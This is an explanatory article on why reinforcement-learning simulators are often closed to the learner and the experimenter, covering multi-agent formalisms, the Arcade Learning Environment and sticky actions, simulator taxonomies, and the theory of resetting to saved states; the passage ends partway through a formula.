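# Why many reinforcement-learning simulators are black boxes to the learner, and what configurable multi-agent environments change

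## What does it mean to call a simulator a black box?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. It tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that lead to more reward. Practice on real machines is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so most attempts take place in a simulator, which is software that computes an artificial world such as a video game or a model of a robot arm.

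Many simulators leave little room for adjustment. Juliani, Gao and colleagues argued in *Unity* (2018, revised 2020) that platforms without flexible configuration turn the simulated world into "a black-box from the perspective of the learning system". A black box here is a simulator whose workings nobody can read or set from outside, so one can only send in actions, observe the results, and start again.

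The group worked for Unity Technologies, which makes the Unity game engine, and their paper introduced the company's toolkit for building training environments, so the complaint also helps promote that toolkit. Lee, Oh and Lee (2026) make a similar complaint about multi-agent benchmarks in *TABX*, a paper on a battle simulator of the same name. They say most of these benchmarks restrict researchers to predefined scenarios or require extensive code changes to create a new task.

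The Unity paper is inconsistent about who the simulator is a black box to. Its abstract refers to the learning system, while its list of requirements for a good simulator refers to control for "the researcher or developer". The agent, the training program and the researcher each deal with a different aspect of the simulator, and distinguishing them requires some formalism.

### The loop, with one agent and with several

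*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016), the paper on a toolkit whose interface became standard, describes the basic loop. At each step the agent takes an action and gets back an observation and a reward. An episode is a series of steps that begins in a randomly drawn starting state and runs until the world reaches a terminal state. The goal is to maximize the expected total reward per episode. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. The learner is the program that collects the record of observations, actions and rewards and uses it to improve the policy.

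An environment is the world the agent acts in, and a simulator is the software that computes it. Liu and David (2026), in *A Reference Architecture of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks*, examined 18 frameworks and noted that practitioners often blur the two terms. In the general design they extracted, the simulator advances the physics or the game, and a layer around it handles restarts, passes in the actions, and computes the observations and rewards. In a program built this way, a designer could expose the observations and rewards without changing the physics, because they are computed separately.

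*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of reinforcement-learning environments, defines the environment more narrowly, as only the states, the actions and the rule that determines how one state leads to the next. The reward, the starting states and the discount factor, a number that sets how much later rewards count, belong to a separate "task" defined on top of the environment. The same environment can then support any number of tasks, and a simulator with a built-in reward offers one of them.

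With several agents, most parts of the loop must be defined separately for each agent. The general model is the partially observable stochastic game, which *PettingZoo* (2020), the paper on a library of multi-agent environments, defines as the tuple ⟨S, s₀, N, (Aᵢ), P, (Rᵢ), (Ωᵢ), (Oᵢ)⟩. For example, two robots, Red and Blue, move on a five-by-five grid. Two corners are marked, and the job is done when each marked corner has a robot on it.

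- S is the set of possible states. The robots cannot share a square, so there are 25 × 24 = 600 arrangements.
- s₀ is the initial state.
- N is the number of agents, here two.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i: north, south, east, west or stay.
- P is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and everyone's actions. On this grid a move fails one time in ten, and if both robots try to enter the same square, neither moves.
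- Rᵢ is agent i's reward function. It gives the agent a number that depends on the state, the joint action and the state that follows.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations agent i could receive. Each robot sees its own square and the eight around it, so Ωᵢ holds every way that patch can look.
- Oᵢ is agent i's observation function, the probability of each observation given the agent's action and the state.

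The notation has no separate symbol for contact between the agents. Red can signal to Blue only if Red's action set contains a signal and Blue's observation function passes it on. Whether the robots can block each other depends on P. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the related point that the environment determines whether an agent sees what the others have just done.

If all the Rᵢ are the same function, the game is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. This is the standard model of a team whose members share one reward but each see only part of the state. Red and Blue form such a team if both receive one point when both marks are covered and nothing otherwise.

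Dec-POMDPs are very hard to solve exactly. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) explains why with a counting argument. A good policy has to consider the agent's whole history, because a single observation rarely reveals the current state. Suppose each of two agents has two actions and two possible observations, and an episode lasts four steps. Each agent can then face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 observation histories, which allows 2¹⁵ = 32,768 deterministic policies per agent and about a billion pairs of policies. A fifth step raises the number of pairs to 2⁶², over four billion billion.

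According to Amato, the most common way to train teams is centralised training with decentralised execution. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) explain that the learning algorithm sees every agent's observations during training, and possibly the full state, but the policies it produces must run without that extra information. Amato adds that nobody seems to have defined the approach formally.

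Value decomposition networks, one of the simpler methods of this kind, use the extra information only during training. Each robot has its own estimate of how much reward will follow if it takes a given action after a given history. The learner adds Red's estimate to Blue's and compares the sum with a target, which is the reward the team has just received plus the estimated value of what comes next. It corrects both estimates to shrink the difference. After training, the sum is no longer needed, and each robot takes the action for which its own estimate is highest. A later method, QMIX, replaces the sum with a learned mixing function that can also take in the full state.

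Some interfaces give the learner that state. The documentation page for AgileRL's *Petting Zoo Wrapper* describes a "state" property that returns a global view of the environment for methods like QMIX. A simulator with this property is no longer entirely a black box, because the learner can read the whole grid, but the learner still can't set the state directly, for example by placing Red on a different square.

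### Who is shut out

In the mildest sense, a simulator is a black box because the agent does not know the rules. Red starts out with no idea that moves sometimes fail or that the corners matter. This is the normal condition of reinforcement learning, and the algorithms fit it. Q-learning, one of the best-known, keeps a table of values Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and after every step makes this correction:

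Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the state that followed, a′ any action available there, γ the discount factor and α the size of the correction. The update does not use P or R as functions. It needs only one sampled outcome, so the rules can stay hidden. This makes the agent's task harder, since it must learn the rules' effects from experience, but that learning is usually what the experimenter wants to study. Someone who hopes to use the policy in the real world also has a reason to keep the rules hidden, because no transition function is available there either. Amato's text covers only methods that build no model of the rules, on the grounds that the vast majority of cooperative methods are of that type.

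A simulator can also be closed to the learner during training if the training program cannot return to a chosen state, make the world easier or harder, or vary its physics from one episode to the next. Juliani and colleagues object mostly to limits of this kind. They want to make curriculum learning possible, in which training starts with a simplified task and the difficulty rises as the agent improves. They credit this technique with near human-level performance in a competition based on the shooter game Doom. They also want to allow domain randomisation, which trains a robot's policy on configurations drawn at random from a chosen range, exposing it to enough variation in lighting, textures and physics to work in a real room. Their toolkit can change gravity at fixed intervals or add obstacles once the agent reaches a given proficiency. They concede that treating the simulation as a black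 box was good enough for certain advances, and cite the program that learned to play Atari games from the screen image.

Liu and David list a component for changing environment parameters during training in four of their 18 frameworks, including Unity's toolkit. Half of the 18 supply learning algorithms and contain no environment, so the component appears in four of the nine that do contain one. The ability to return to an earlier state is a separate feature, and its value to a learner depends on which states the learner can return to.

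A simulator can also be a black box to the experimenter. A researcher might want to know whether Red and Blue learn to divide the corners between them because they share a reward or because they can see each other approaching. To find out, the researcher has to change the reward while leaving the observations alone, then do the reverse, training a new pair of agents each time. If the simulator fixes the observations, rewards and contact between agents, the researcher can't make that comparison, however well the agents learn.

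Anyone who has the source code can rewrite a closed simulator, so for the experimenter the main obstacle is the work involved. Lee and colleagues describe that work as maintaining several environment implementations that are often incompatible with one another. They compare ten simulators, including their own, and six of them require writing code to create a new scenario. Their own simulator lets users change four groups of settings without programming: the fighting units, the terrain, the skill of the scripted opponents, and the physics. The reward function is not among them, so a researcher can't assume that a "configurable" simulator lets them change the part that matters for their question.

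These kinds of closure can occur separately. A learner can vary gravity between episodes while the agent it trains gets no information about gravity. A simulator might let the learner return to any saved state even though no one can change its reward. The Unity paper treats the learner and the researcher as one, which is partly understandable because a person normally designs the curriculum that the training program follows. But a simulator that meets the training program's needs may still be useless to someone who wants to change what the agents can see.

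### Two calls and what they leave out

If the simulator that runs Red and Blue is closed, it accepts two calls. In the style of the Farama Foundation's *Parallel API* documentation, which describes the current PettingZoo interface for agents that act simultaneously, they look like this:

```
observations, infos = env.reset(seed=42)
observations, rewards, terminations, truncations, infos = env.step({"red": "north", "blue": "stay"})
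```

The reset call starts a new episode and returns what each robot sees. The seed is a number that fixes the random draws, so the same start can be reproduced. The step call takes one action per robot, advances the world, and returns each robot's new observation and reward, two markers for whether the episode has finished or been cut short, and any other information the designer included. Real gridworlds use the same two calls. In the example on POGEMA's *PettingZoo* page, the experimenter sets the grid size and the number of agents when creating the environment, then runs it with reset and step.

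The learner can find out a good deal from the two calls alone. By running a thousand episodes, it can measure how often a given pair of policies covers both corners within fifty steps. It can also see that moves sometimes fail, although Red may misread the reason. Suppose Red tries to move north into an empty square and stays where it is. The move may have failed by chance, or Blue, two squares to the north and just outside Red's view, may have tried to enter the same square. Red's observation is identical in both cases. The learner also has Blue's action and observations, so it can usually work out which happened.

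The learner also can't directly find out what would have happened if Red had gone west at step 12 instead of east, because reset returns the simulator only to the start of the episode. The learner can restart with the same seed and repeat the first eleven pairs of actions, but this works only if the seed controls all of the simulator's randomness, and the learner must replay those eleven steps for every alternative it wants to try.

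The experimenter wants to know how the robots would behave if the environment were different. Would they still split up if each could see the whole grid, or if each earned a point for its own arrival? Would they behave differently if they could pass through one another? More episodes cannot answer these questions, because every episode uses the same P, rewards and observation functions.

A researcher can work around part of the problem by putting code between the simulator and the robots. This code can blank out squares in a robot's observation, pass Blue's view to Red, or replace the reward with one calculated from what the step call returned. It cannot show either robot a square that the simulator never returns, and it cannot let two robots pass through each other, because the simulator works out collisions inside the step call.

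## Why were so many simulators built closed?

Many well-known simulators are closed because they run finished games that companies wrote for human players. The main example is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which connects learning programs to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977 (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012). It is built on Stella, a program that imitates the console's hardware and runs the original game code. The ALE passes one of 18 joystick actions to the game and returns the screen image or the console's 128 bytes of memory to the learner. A separate layer reads the score and normally uses the change in score from one frame to the next as the reward.

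The rules, graphics and scoring all come from the game cartridge. A researcher could program a different reward in the software around the game, but would have to alter the game's machine code to change how the aliens move in Space Invaders.

Bellemare and colleagues considered this an advantage. They wanted to measure general competence, meaning one program's ability to do well at many tasks without being tailored to each. They argued that testing this on a handful of adjustable problems was flawed by definition, because researchers end up fitting their methods to the problems. They wanted tasks from an independent party so that the experimenter's bias could not shape them. Atari games also took little compute to run, so the ALE could produce up to 6,000 frames per second, compared with the console's 60.

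StarCraft environments are also built on a commercial engine. The benchmark that Ellis and colleagues revised in *SMACv2* runs on StarCraft II, a strategy game from Blizzard Entertainment. Researchers can choose the armies and how much of the game's output each unit receives, but Blizzard owns the code that resolves movement and combat.

### Memorising an Atari game

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers. In the original ALE, each game started in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same outcome. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explained in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that this was a problem for a test of learning because an agent could score well with an open-loop policy, which ignores observations and plays a fixed sequence of actions.

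An algorithm named the Brute was tested to show how far memorising could go. It stores the histories it has met, and the rewards that followed, in a tree. Because the game responds the same way every time, the Brute needs to try a branch only once to learn its reward. It then replays the best sequence it has found, with an occasional random action to look for a better one. In an earlier test under a different protocol, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

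Machado and colleagues recommended a remedy they called sticky actions. If the agent chooses action a at time t, the environment executes

Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς, or Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς

where Aₜ₋₁ is the action it executed just before. They set ς to 0.25. Suppose the agent switches to a new action and holds it. The old action then runs for exactly k extra frames with probability ςᵏ(1 − ς). (The paper prints this formula with ς and 1 − ς swapped.) Three times out of four there is no delay, and the average delay is ς/(1 − ς), or a third of a frame. At the console's normal speed that is about one 180th of a second.

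This small disturbance severely hurt the Brute's performance. The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of training, without and with sticky actions. DQN, or deep Q-network, is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table of values. Sarsa is an older method, used here with hand-designed features of the screen.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Sarsa | Sarsa, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
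|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

Machado and colleagues concluded that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute. That is fair relative to the other algorithms, although Sarsa also lost nearly a fifth of its score on Asterix and Space Invaders. *Dopamine* (2018), a paper on a software framework for such experiments, reports that sticky actions usually lower the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, a later method built on DQN, but that Rainbow still scores higher.

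Machado and colleagues wanted a method that needed no changes inside Stella, since changing the dynamics of the games would have been very hard. Sticky actions met this need because they alter only what reaches the joystick. Other researchers had varied the start of the game instead, for instance by having the agent do nothing for a random number of frames. After the start, though, the game is as deterministic as before, and methods like the Brute still do well. Ellis and colleagues later found a similar weakness in the original StarCraft benchmark, where policies that used only the time step could win some battles.

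### What the ALE has gained since

Juliani and colleagues wrote in 2020 that an ALE game, once launched, is "immutable and a complete black box from the perspective of the agent". They also listed determinism and control by a single agent among its drawbacks. Some of this was already out of date, because ALE had added an option to repeat actions at random in June 2015 and a choice of game modes and difficulties in December 2017, according to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes*.

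The modes come from switches on the original console, so they offer only the variations the game's programmers included. Some are quite useful for experiments. Space Invaders has 16 single-player modes, with options including faster bombs and invisible aliens.

Support for several players took longer. *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) trained two agents to play Pong, but the researchers had to modify existing code because its link to the emulator allowed only one player. In *Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment*, Black, Terry and Santos (2020) published a general solution as a separate package. Its step call takes a list of actions and returns a list of rewards, one for each player. The package covers 18 games, or 24 if variants that play very differently are counted separately.

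Black and colleagues' work shows which parts of a finished game a researcher can change. The maze game Entombed had no official scoring for two players, so they wrote two reward functions based on the manual. In the competitive one, a player is rewarded when the opponent loses a life. In the cooperative one, both players receive a point for each section of the maze they pass.

They had much less control over what each player sees. In their example code, both policies receive the same screen image, so neither player has private information. The tank game Combat has modes that hide the tanks except when they fire or hit an obstacle, but none of the modes Black and colleagues describe hides just one tank.

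In September 2021, the Arcade Learning Environment gained a function called setRAM, which overwrites the console's memory during a run. The release notes suggest using it to alter a game's dynamics. Researchers can therefore change a game after launching it, but they first have to work out what each of the 128 bytes of memory does in that game. The 2024 release added continuous joystick control, and the May 2026 release mostly improved speed and let the software run in a web browser.

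The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists the current settings. Users can choose between colour images, greyscale images and raw memory, and can set the mode, difficulty and stickiness, which is 25% by default in the newest version of each game. The page lists no setting for the reward function and refers readers to the games' manuals for details of the rewards.

### Physics compiled before the run

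Robot simulators are closed for a more technical reason. MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used to simulate robots and other jointed bodies, compiles a description of the bodies and joints into a fixed internal form before the simulation starts. This helps make each step fast, which matters because some learning algorithms need billions of steps. But it also makes it harder to build game-like worlds in which many objects appear and disappear during a run, as Juliani and colleagues noted in 2020.

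Compilation restricts experimenters much less than an Atari cartridge does. Merrick, Heiner and colleagues (2023), in *CoRL*, observe that the DeepMind Control Suite, which is built on MuJoCo, gives precise control over the physics and objects through text files. An experimenter can lengthen a robot's leg or put a second robot beside it before starting a new run, but compilation makes it difficult to do things like add the second robot halfway through an episode.

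### One class and one agent

OpenAI Gym spread closed design to environments that were not built on an old game or physics engine. Each Gym environment is a single class, a unit of code that bundles data with the functions that use it. The class contains the code for the world's rules, the observations and the reward. Someone who wants to change only the reward has to edit the class, copy it, or add code around it.

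Merrick and colleagues call such classes "monolithic" and complain that Gym lacks effective tools for creating and altering environments. They present their own library, CoRL, as the answer. It keeps Gym's step and reset calls as its external interface, but splits observations, rewards and the conditions for ending an episode into separate parts that users configure in text files.

The success of that design suggests that the two calls never required a closed environment. Gym's first release had some adjustable tasks, such as reversing a sequence of symbols, which the user could make harder by choosing a longer sequence. But Gym let each environment's author decide whether to offer such settings, and an author who wanted only a working benchmark had little reason to do the extra work.

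Gym's step function also worked for only one agent, and that limit was harder to get around. Brockman and colleagues listed multi-agent tasks as future work, along with sequences of increasingly difficult ones. Six years later, *Unified Distributed Environment* (2022) noted that multi-agent support was still pending.

By then, much software relied on the single-agent version. Terry (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives a rough count of 669 installable packages that depended on Gym, compared with five multi-agent learning libraries with large user bases. Terry attributes the gap to the lack of a standard multi-agent interface, which PettingZoo, Terry's own project, was meant to supply. The comparison is loose because it counts every package that uses Gym but only the popular multi-agent libraries. Still, it shows that the ready-made tools were mostly for single-agent learning.

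Gym's maintained successor is Gymnasium. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) lists tools for easily customising environments among the software's main features, so the complaint that environments are hard to alter applies less to current software than it did to Gym.

### Fixed so that scores could be compared

Some environments are closed on purpose. Brockman and colleagues pointed out that results from before and after a change to an environment are no longer comparable, so they promised to give an environment a new version number whenever its behaviour changed. For example, CartPole-v0, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, would become CartPole-v1.

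Bellemare and colleagues also wanted to compare methods. They tuned theirs on five Atari games, then tested them on 50 others chosen at random from a list of 123. Such a comparison depends on the games staying the same. If each laboratory adjusted the test games, a higher score might only mean that the laboratory had made its games easier.

Adjustable settings also make results harder to keep track of. The ALE once registered 960 Atari environments, because different combinations of game, observation type, sticky actions and other settings had their own names. A release in April 2025 cut the number to 210. The documentation still warns users to check the settings before comparing training curves, since sticky actions can lower an agent's performance.

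Using the same game did not guarantee that researchers ran the same test. Machado and colleagues found that researchers using the same Atari games disagreed about when to end a training episode. Some stopped when the agent lost a life, and others waited until the game was over. Researchers also measured the amount of training differently. An early benchmark gave every agent the same number of episodes, which favoured agents that learned quickly, because in many games a better player survives longer and so gets more practice per episode. Researchers disagree about how much configurable environments add to this problem or help solve it.

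### Four classes of simulator

Juliani and colleagues sorted simulators into four classes according to how much freedom they give users to create environments.

| Class | What it provides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | One fixed world | CartPole, the Atari game Pitfall!, Obstacle Tower |
| Environment suite | A set of worlds packaged together, usually as a benchmark | The ALE, ProcGen, AI2Thor |
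| Domain-specific platform | Tools for creating tasks of one kind, such as walking or first-person navigation | MuJoCo, DeepMind Lab, VizDoom, Project Malmo |
| General platform | Tools for creating almost any world | Unity with its ML-Agents toolkit |

The only entry in the top class is Unity, the engine made by Juliani and colleagues' employer. They accept that other game engines, such as Unreal, could serve as general platforms, but say those engines lacked interfaces designed for AI research. Merrick and colleagues, who had a competing product, describe the Unity toolkit as "a more closed ecosystem". Their own library can connect to any simulator with some integration work, whereas Unity's toolkit is tied to Unity.

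The classes describe what a package offers its users, so packages built on the same engine can fall into different classes. Some of the same authors built Obstacle Tower in Unity, yet they place it in the lowest class. Its designer could change anything in it, but someone who downloads the finished version gets one environment. AI2Thor, a collection of indoor scenes that also uses Unity, is in the second class.

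An environment classed as "fixed" can still vary a great deal. Each episode of Obstacle Tower has a hundred randomly generated floors, with rooms that may contain puzzles, obstacles or enemies. The simulator randomizes these features itself, which is little help to an experimenter who wants to change one feature at a time.

The four classes are only a rough guide for experiments with several agents. They rank simulators by the range of worlds a developer can build, so a high-ranking simulator may still lack ready-made settings for observations, rewards and contact between agents. In the Unity toolkit, for example, a developer can change the reward function at any point in a simulation, but only by writing a script.

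### How open simulators are today

The Unity classification dates from 2020, and more recent surveys give only a partial picture. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* began with 2,183 papers and selected more than 200 environments to study. It describes a "Wild West" of competing testbeds, in which researchers often choose an environment because it is popular rather than suited to their question. The survey classifies environments along seven dimensions, including the number of agents, how much they can observe, and the form of the reward, but none of them covers how much of an environment its users can change.

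The closest figures are the two small counts from 2026 already mentioned. Lee and colleagues counted simulators that need programming for a new scenario, and Liu and David counted frameworks that can change parameters during training. Neither sample is representative, and Lee and colleagues chose theirs to show the advantages of their own simulator. The counts also measure different kinds of openness, since a simulator can let users design new scenarios without code and still keep every parameter constant during training.

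## What does a learner gain from being able to reset the simulator?

A closed simulator lets the learner restart an episode only from the beginning. Many simulators could easily allow restarts from other points, since a program can usually save its current state and load it later. Loading a saved state changes where an episode starts but leaves the rules, observations and rewards the same. This can make training faster, but an experimenter cannot use it to find out how the agents would behave in a different environment.

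### Three kinds of access

Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*, distinguish three kinds of access to a simulator:

- Online access allows the learner to take an action or to restart from the beginning. The step and reset calls of a closed simulator provide exactly this.
- Local access also allows the learner to return to any state it has already visited.
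- A generative model, also known as random access, allows the learner to choose any state and any action, and returns a reward and a sample of the next state.

With local access, the learner can find out what would have happened if Red had gone west at step 12 by loading the state it saved after step 11 and sending Red west, instead of replaying the first eleven steps. A generative model lets it put the robots in any of their 600 arrangements, including ones they have never reached.

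Li (2025) explains in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with a generative model can imitate local access, and one with local access can imitate online access. The generative model is therefore the most powerful of the three. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that a generative model effectively eliminates the need for exploration, because the learner can study a state without first finding a way to reach it.

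Resetting to any state is the hardest kind of access to provide, because it requires a way to identify which states are possible. For a robot arm, these are the combinations of position and speed that obey the laws of physics. For a video game, they are the images the game can produce. Yin and colleagues point out that local access, which lets the learner reset only to states it has already visited, avoids this problem because those states must be possible.

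### A chain of twenty steps

A chain of 20 steps, with two actions at each, shows where the savings come from. The right action takes the agent to the next step, and the wrong one ends the episode. The only reward is at the end of the chain. An agent that acts at random reaches it with probability 1/2²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average.

With local access, the learner can save the furthest state the agent has reached and restart there after each mistake. A random guess is right half the time, so each step takes two tries on average, and the whole chain takes about 40 tries.

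This comparison exaggerates the value of resets, because random play is a poor way to explore. A learner with only online access can record which actions failed, send the agent along the part of the chain it has already solved, and then try something new. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, note that such methods easily solve these chains without resets. The methods follow optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means treating an untried action as if it might lead to a high reward.

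| Strategy | Access | Average number of actions needed to reach the end |
|---|---|---|
| Act at random | Online | 2,097,150 |
| Repeat the solved part, then try an action that has not failed | Online | 125 |
| Guess at random from the furthest state | Local | 40 |
| Try an action that has not failed from the furthest state | Local | 30 |

Most of the improvement comes from remembering failures. Resets then cut the number of actions from 125 to 30 because the agent doesn't have to repeat steps it has already solved. This saving grows with the length of the chain. A 100-step chain takes an average of 2,625 actions without resets and 150 with them.

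Even a restart from the beginning can help if it comes at the right time. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) examines agents that return to the start partway through an episode while keeping what they have learned. Restarting saves time for an agent that has wandered away from the goal but delays one that was already close, so the net effect depends on the environment and how often the restarts occur.

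### Restarting where the learner is uncertain

In a large environment, the learner can't list everything it has tried, and it may not know which state counts as the furthest. The algorithm of Yin and colleagues instead restarts from states whose value is uncertain:

1. The learner saves the states that the agent visits, and discards the oldest when it runs out of room.
2. Before each episode, it chooses at random whether to start from the beginning or from a saved state.
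3. If it chooses a saved state, it draws a batch of them and estimates how uncertain it is about the value of each action in each state. It loads the state with the most uncertain action and takes that action.
4. The agent then acts as usual until the episode ends, and the learner updates the agent from the results.

The researchers measured uncertainty in several ways. One agent trained a group of neural networks and used the disagreement among their predictions as its measure. For Atari games, one measure shrank the screen to 12 by 12 pixels with eight levels of brightness, then counted how often the agent had seen each simplified image. In those games the learner rated only the states and chose the first action at random.

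One test environment, Deep Sea, resembles the chain. The agent starts in the top left corner of a 50-by-50 grid and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. It earns a point only if it goes right every time, and each move to the right carries a small penalty. Random play would succeed about once in 2⁵⁰ episodes, or more than a quadrillion. Four agents each had 300,000 steps, or about 6,000 episodes. Without resets, only the agent with the group of networks scored clearly above zero. All four scored significantly higher with resets.

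The other main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to perform a long series of actions before scoring. With resets, a fairly simple agent learned a policy that scored about 7,100 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human. This was not a record even in 2023. Go-Explore, an earlier algorithm that also returns to saved states, had reached 43,000 with the help of rules tailored to Atari games. Yin and colleagues' agent sometimes scored as high as 14,300 during training, but it did not learn to play that well consistently.

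Resets did not help in every task. They made little difference in the game Venture, where rewards are more frequent, or for two of the three agents tested on the easier version of a pole-balancing task. In Pitfall, agents scored no points with or without resets. Yin and colleagues suspect this is because the player sees only part of the game's state. These results suggest that resets are most useful when rewards are rare and hard to reach, as in the chain.

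Restarts can also distort what an agent learns, depending on how it stores values, as Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018) explain in *Exploring Restart Distributions*. A table has a separate entry for each state, so practice in one state cannot spoil the entry for another. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so extra practice in some can make it less accurate in others, including those near the normal start. Tavakoli and colleagues limited restarted episodes to 10% of the agent's steps, and performance improved in all four of their simulated control tasks. Yin and colleagues found that an agent did badly at Montezuma's Revenge if it never started from the beginning, possibly because it forgot how to play the opening.

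### When resets make learning tractable

Theorists call a problem tractable if the number of samples a learner needs to find a good policy grows as a fixed power of quantities such as episode length, and intractable if it grows exponentially.

*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) proves that local access makes a broad class of problems tractable for value-based learning. The learner starts with a set of candidate value functions, each of which predicts the total future reward for every state and action. The proof requires that the correct function be among the candidates and that a single mixture of states cover reasonably well everything any policy might reach. A game with an enormous number of possible screen images can still meet the second condition if it has only a few underlying situations.

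Resets help the learner check its candidate value estimates. The value of an action should equal the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, averaged over all possible outcomes. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads equally often to a state worth 0 and a state worth 10. Its correct value is 5, but every single outcome is off by 5, so even the correct estimate has a squared error of 25. From single outcomes, the learner can't tell this noise from a real mistake.

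With online access, the learner may never see the same state again. With local access, it can return to the state, take the action 100 times, and compare the candidate with the average outcome. The expected squared error due to chance then falls from 25 to 0.25. Mhammedi and colleagues' algorithm, SimGolf, makes this kind of check and, ignoring logarithmic factors, needs a number of samples on the order of

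H⁵C² log(|Q|/δ) / ε⁴

Here H is the length of an episode, C measures how hard the states are to cover, |Q| is the number of candidates, ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward, and δ is the acceptable probability of failure.

SimGolf needs few samples but too much computation to be practical. Mhammedi and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs less computation but stronger assumptions. Their theorem shows that local access is sufficient under SimGolf's assumptions. They conjecture that online access would not be, but they have not proved it.

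Policy learning is harder. Here the learner has a set of candidate policies but no value functions, and it must find a policy nearly as good as the best in the set. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that this can remain intractable even with local access or a generative model.

Their proof uses a harder version of the chain, in which a wrong action moves the agent onto a losing track instead of ending the episode. The agent sees only a picture of its position, and each position has so many possible pictures that the agent is unlikely to see the same one twice. The learner can return to any picture it has seen, but it can't tell whether that picture belongs to the winning track. Saving the furthest state therefore doesn't help, because the learner doesn't know which states represent progress.

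A generative model doesn't solve the problem. If the chain has 20 steps, each winning position has about a million possible pictures and each losing position has about a trillion, so a picture chosen at random almost certainly shows a losing position.

This result is consistent with Mhammedi and colleagues' theorem because a set of value functions can contain much more information about the environment than a set of policies. Without that information, the learner in the difficult chain would have to consider a set of value functions so large that the logarithm of its size grows exponentially with the chain's length.

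Krishnamurthy and colleagues also studied exploratory resets, in which the simulator starts the agent in a random state from a distribution that covers the environment well. These resets also fail on their own if the best policy may be missing from the set of policies. In the proof, a quarter of the random starts are on a winning track, a quarter are on a decoy track where the final reward is reversed, and the rest are on a losing track that gives a reward half the time. The correct sequence of actions always succeeds from the winning track and never from the decoy, so it succeeds half the time overall. Every other fixed sequence also succeeds half the time, so the learner can't tell which is correct.

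Combining exploratory resets with local access solves this problem. The exploratory reset gives the learner a picture from the last step of the chain, and local access lets it return to that picture and try each action many times. If an action yields a reward every time or never, the picture is from the winning or decoy track. If it yields a reward about half the time, the picture is from the losing track. Once the learner has sorted the pictures from the last step, it can use them to sort the pictures from the step before, and so on back to the start.

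Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that a more elaborate version of this method is tractable in environments where many pictures represent a few underlying states. But someone has to supply an exploratory distribution that covers those states well, which may be difficult in a new environment.

### Restoring a whole team

With several agents, loading the simulator's saved state restores the grid but not the agents' memories. *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) describes a decentralised team as agents that each keep and update their own memory. If the learner returns Red and Blue to step 11 with their memories from step 50, they will act on events that have not happened yet. The learner therefore has to save each robot's memory along with the state of the grid.

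The other agents' policies matter too, because Blue is effectively part of Red's environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes this precise by showing that fixing some agents' policies turns a multi-agent environment into one with fewer agents. If Blue has kept training since the learner saved the state, Red faces a different problem after the reset. To compare two of Red's actions fairly, the learner should use the same version of Blue for both.

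Exact resets can also mislead an agent that sees only part of the state. Jiang (2025) warns in *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* that policies trained this way may come to depend on hidden information. Suppose the learner saves a state in which Blue is two squares north of Red, just outside Red's view, and about to move south. Each time the learner loads this state, Red tries to go north and fails, so Red learns to avoid going north. But Red would see the same thing if Blue were on the other side of the grid and the way were clear.

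A correct reset would keep what Red has seen and choose Blue's position at random, weighting each possible position by its probability given Red's history. Jiang notes that doing this exactly is often infeasible. One simple method is to simulate many episodes and discard those that don't match the history, but the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with its length.

### Joint actions and Markov games

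More agents also mean more combinations of actions to test. Red and Blue have five actions each, so together they have 25 joint actions. Ten such robots would have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625. A generative model lets the learner test any joint action in any state, but testing them all would take too long.

Most theoretical work on this problem concerns Markov games, in which each player has its own reward and all players see the full state. *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2020) studied a generative model for games where one player's gain is the other's loss. The number of samples its guarantee requires grows with the product of the players' action counts.

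Li, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, replaced the product with a sum. For ten robots, the relevant number falls from nearly ten million to 50. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs about

H⁴S(A₁ + … + Aₘ) / ε²

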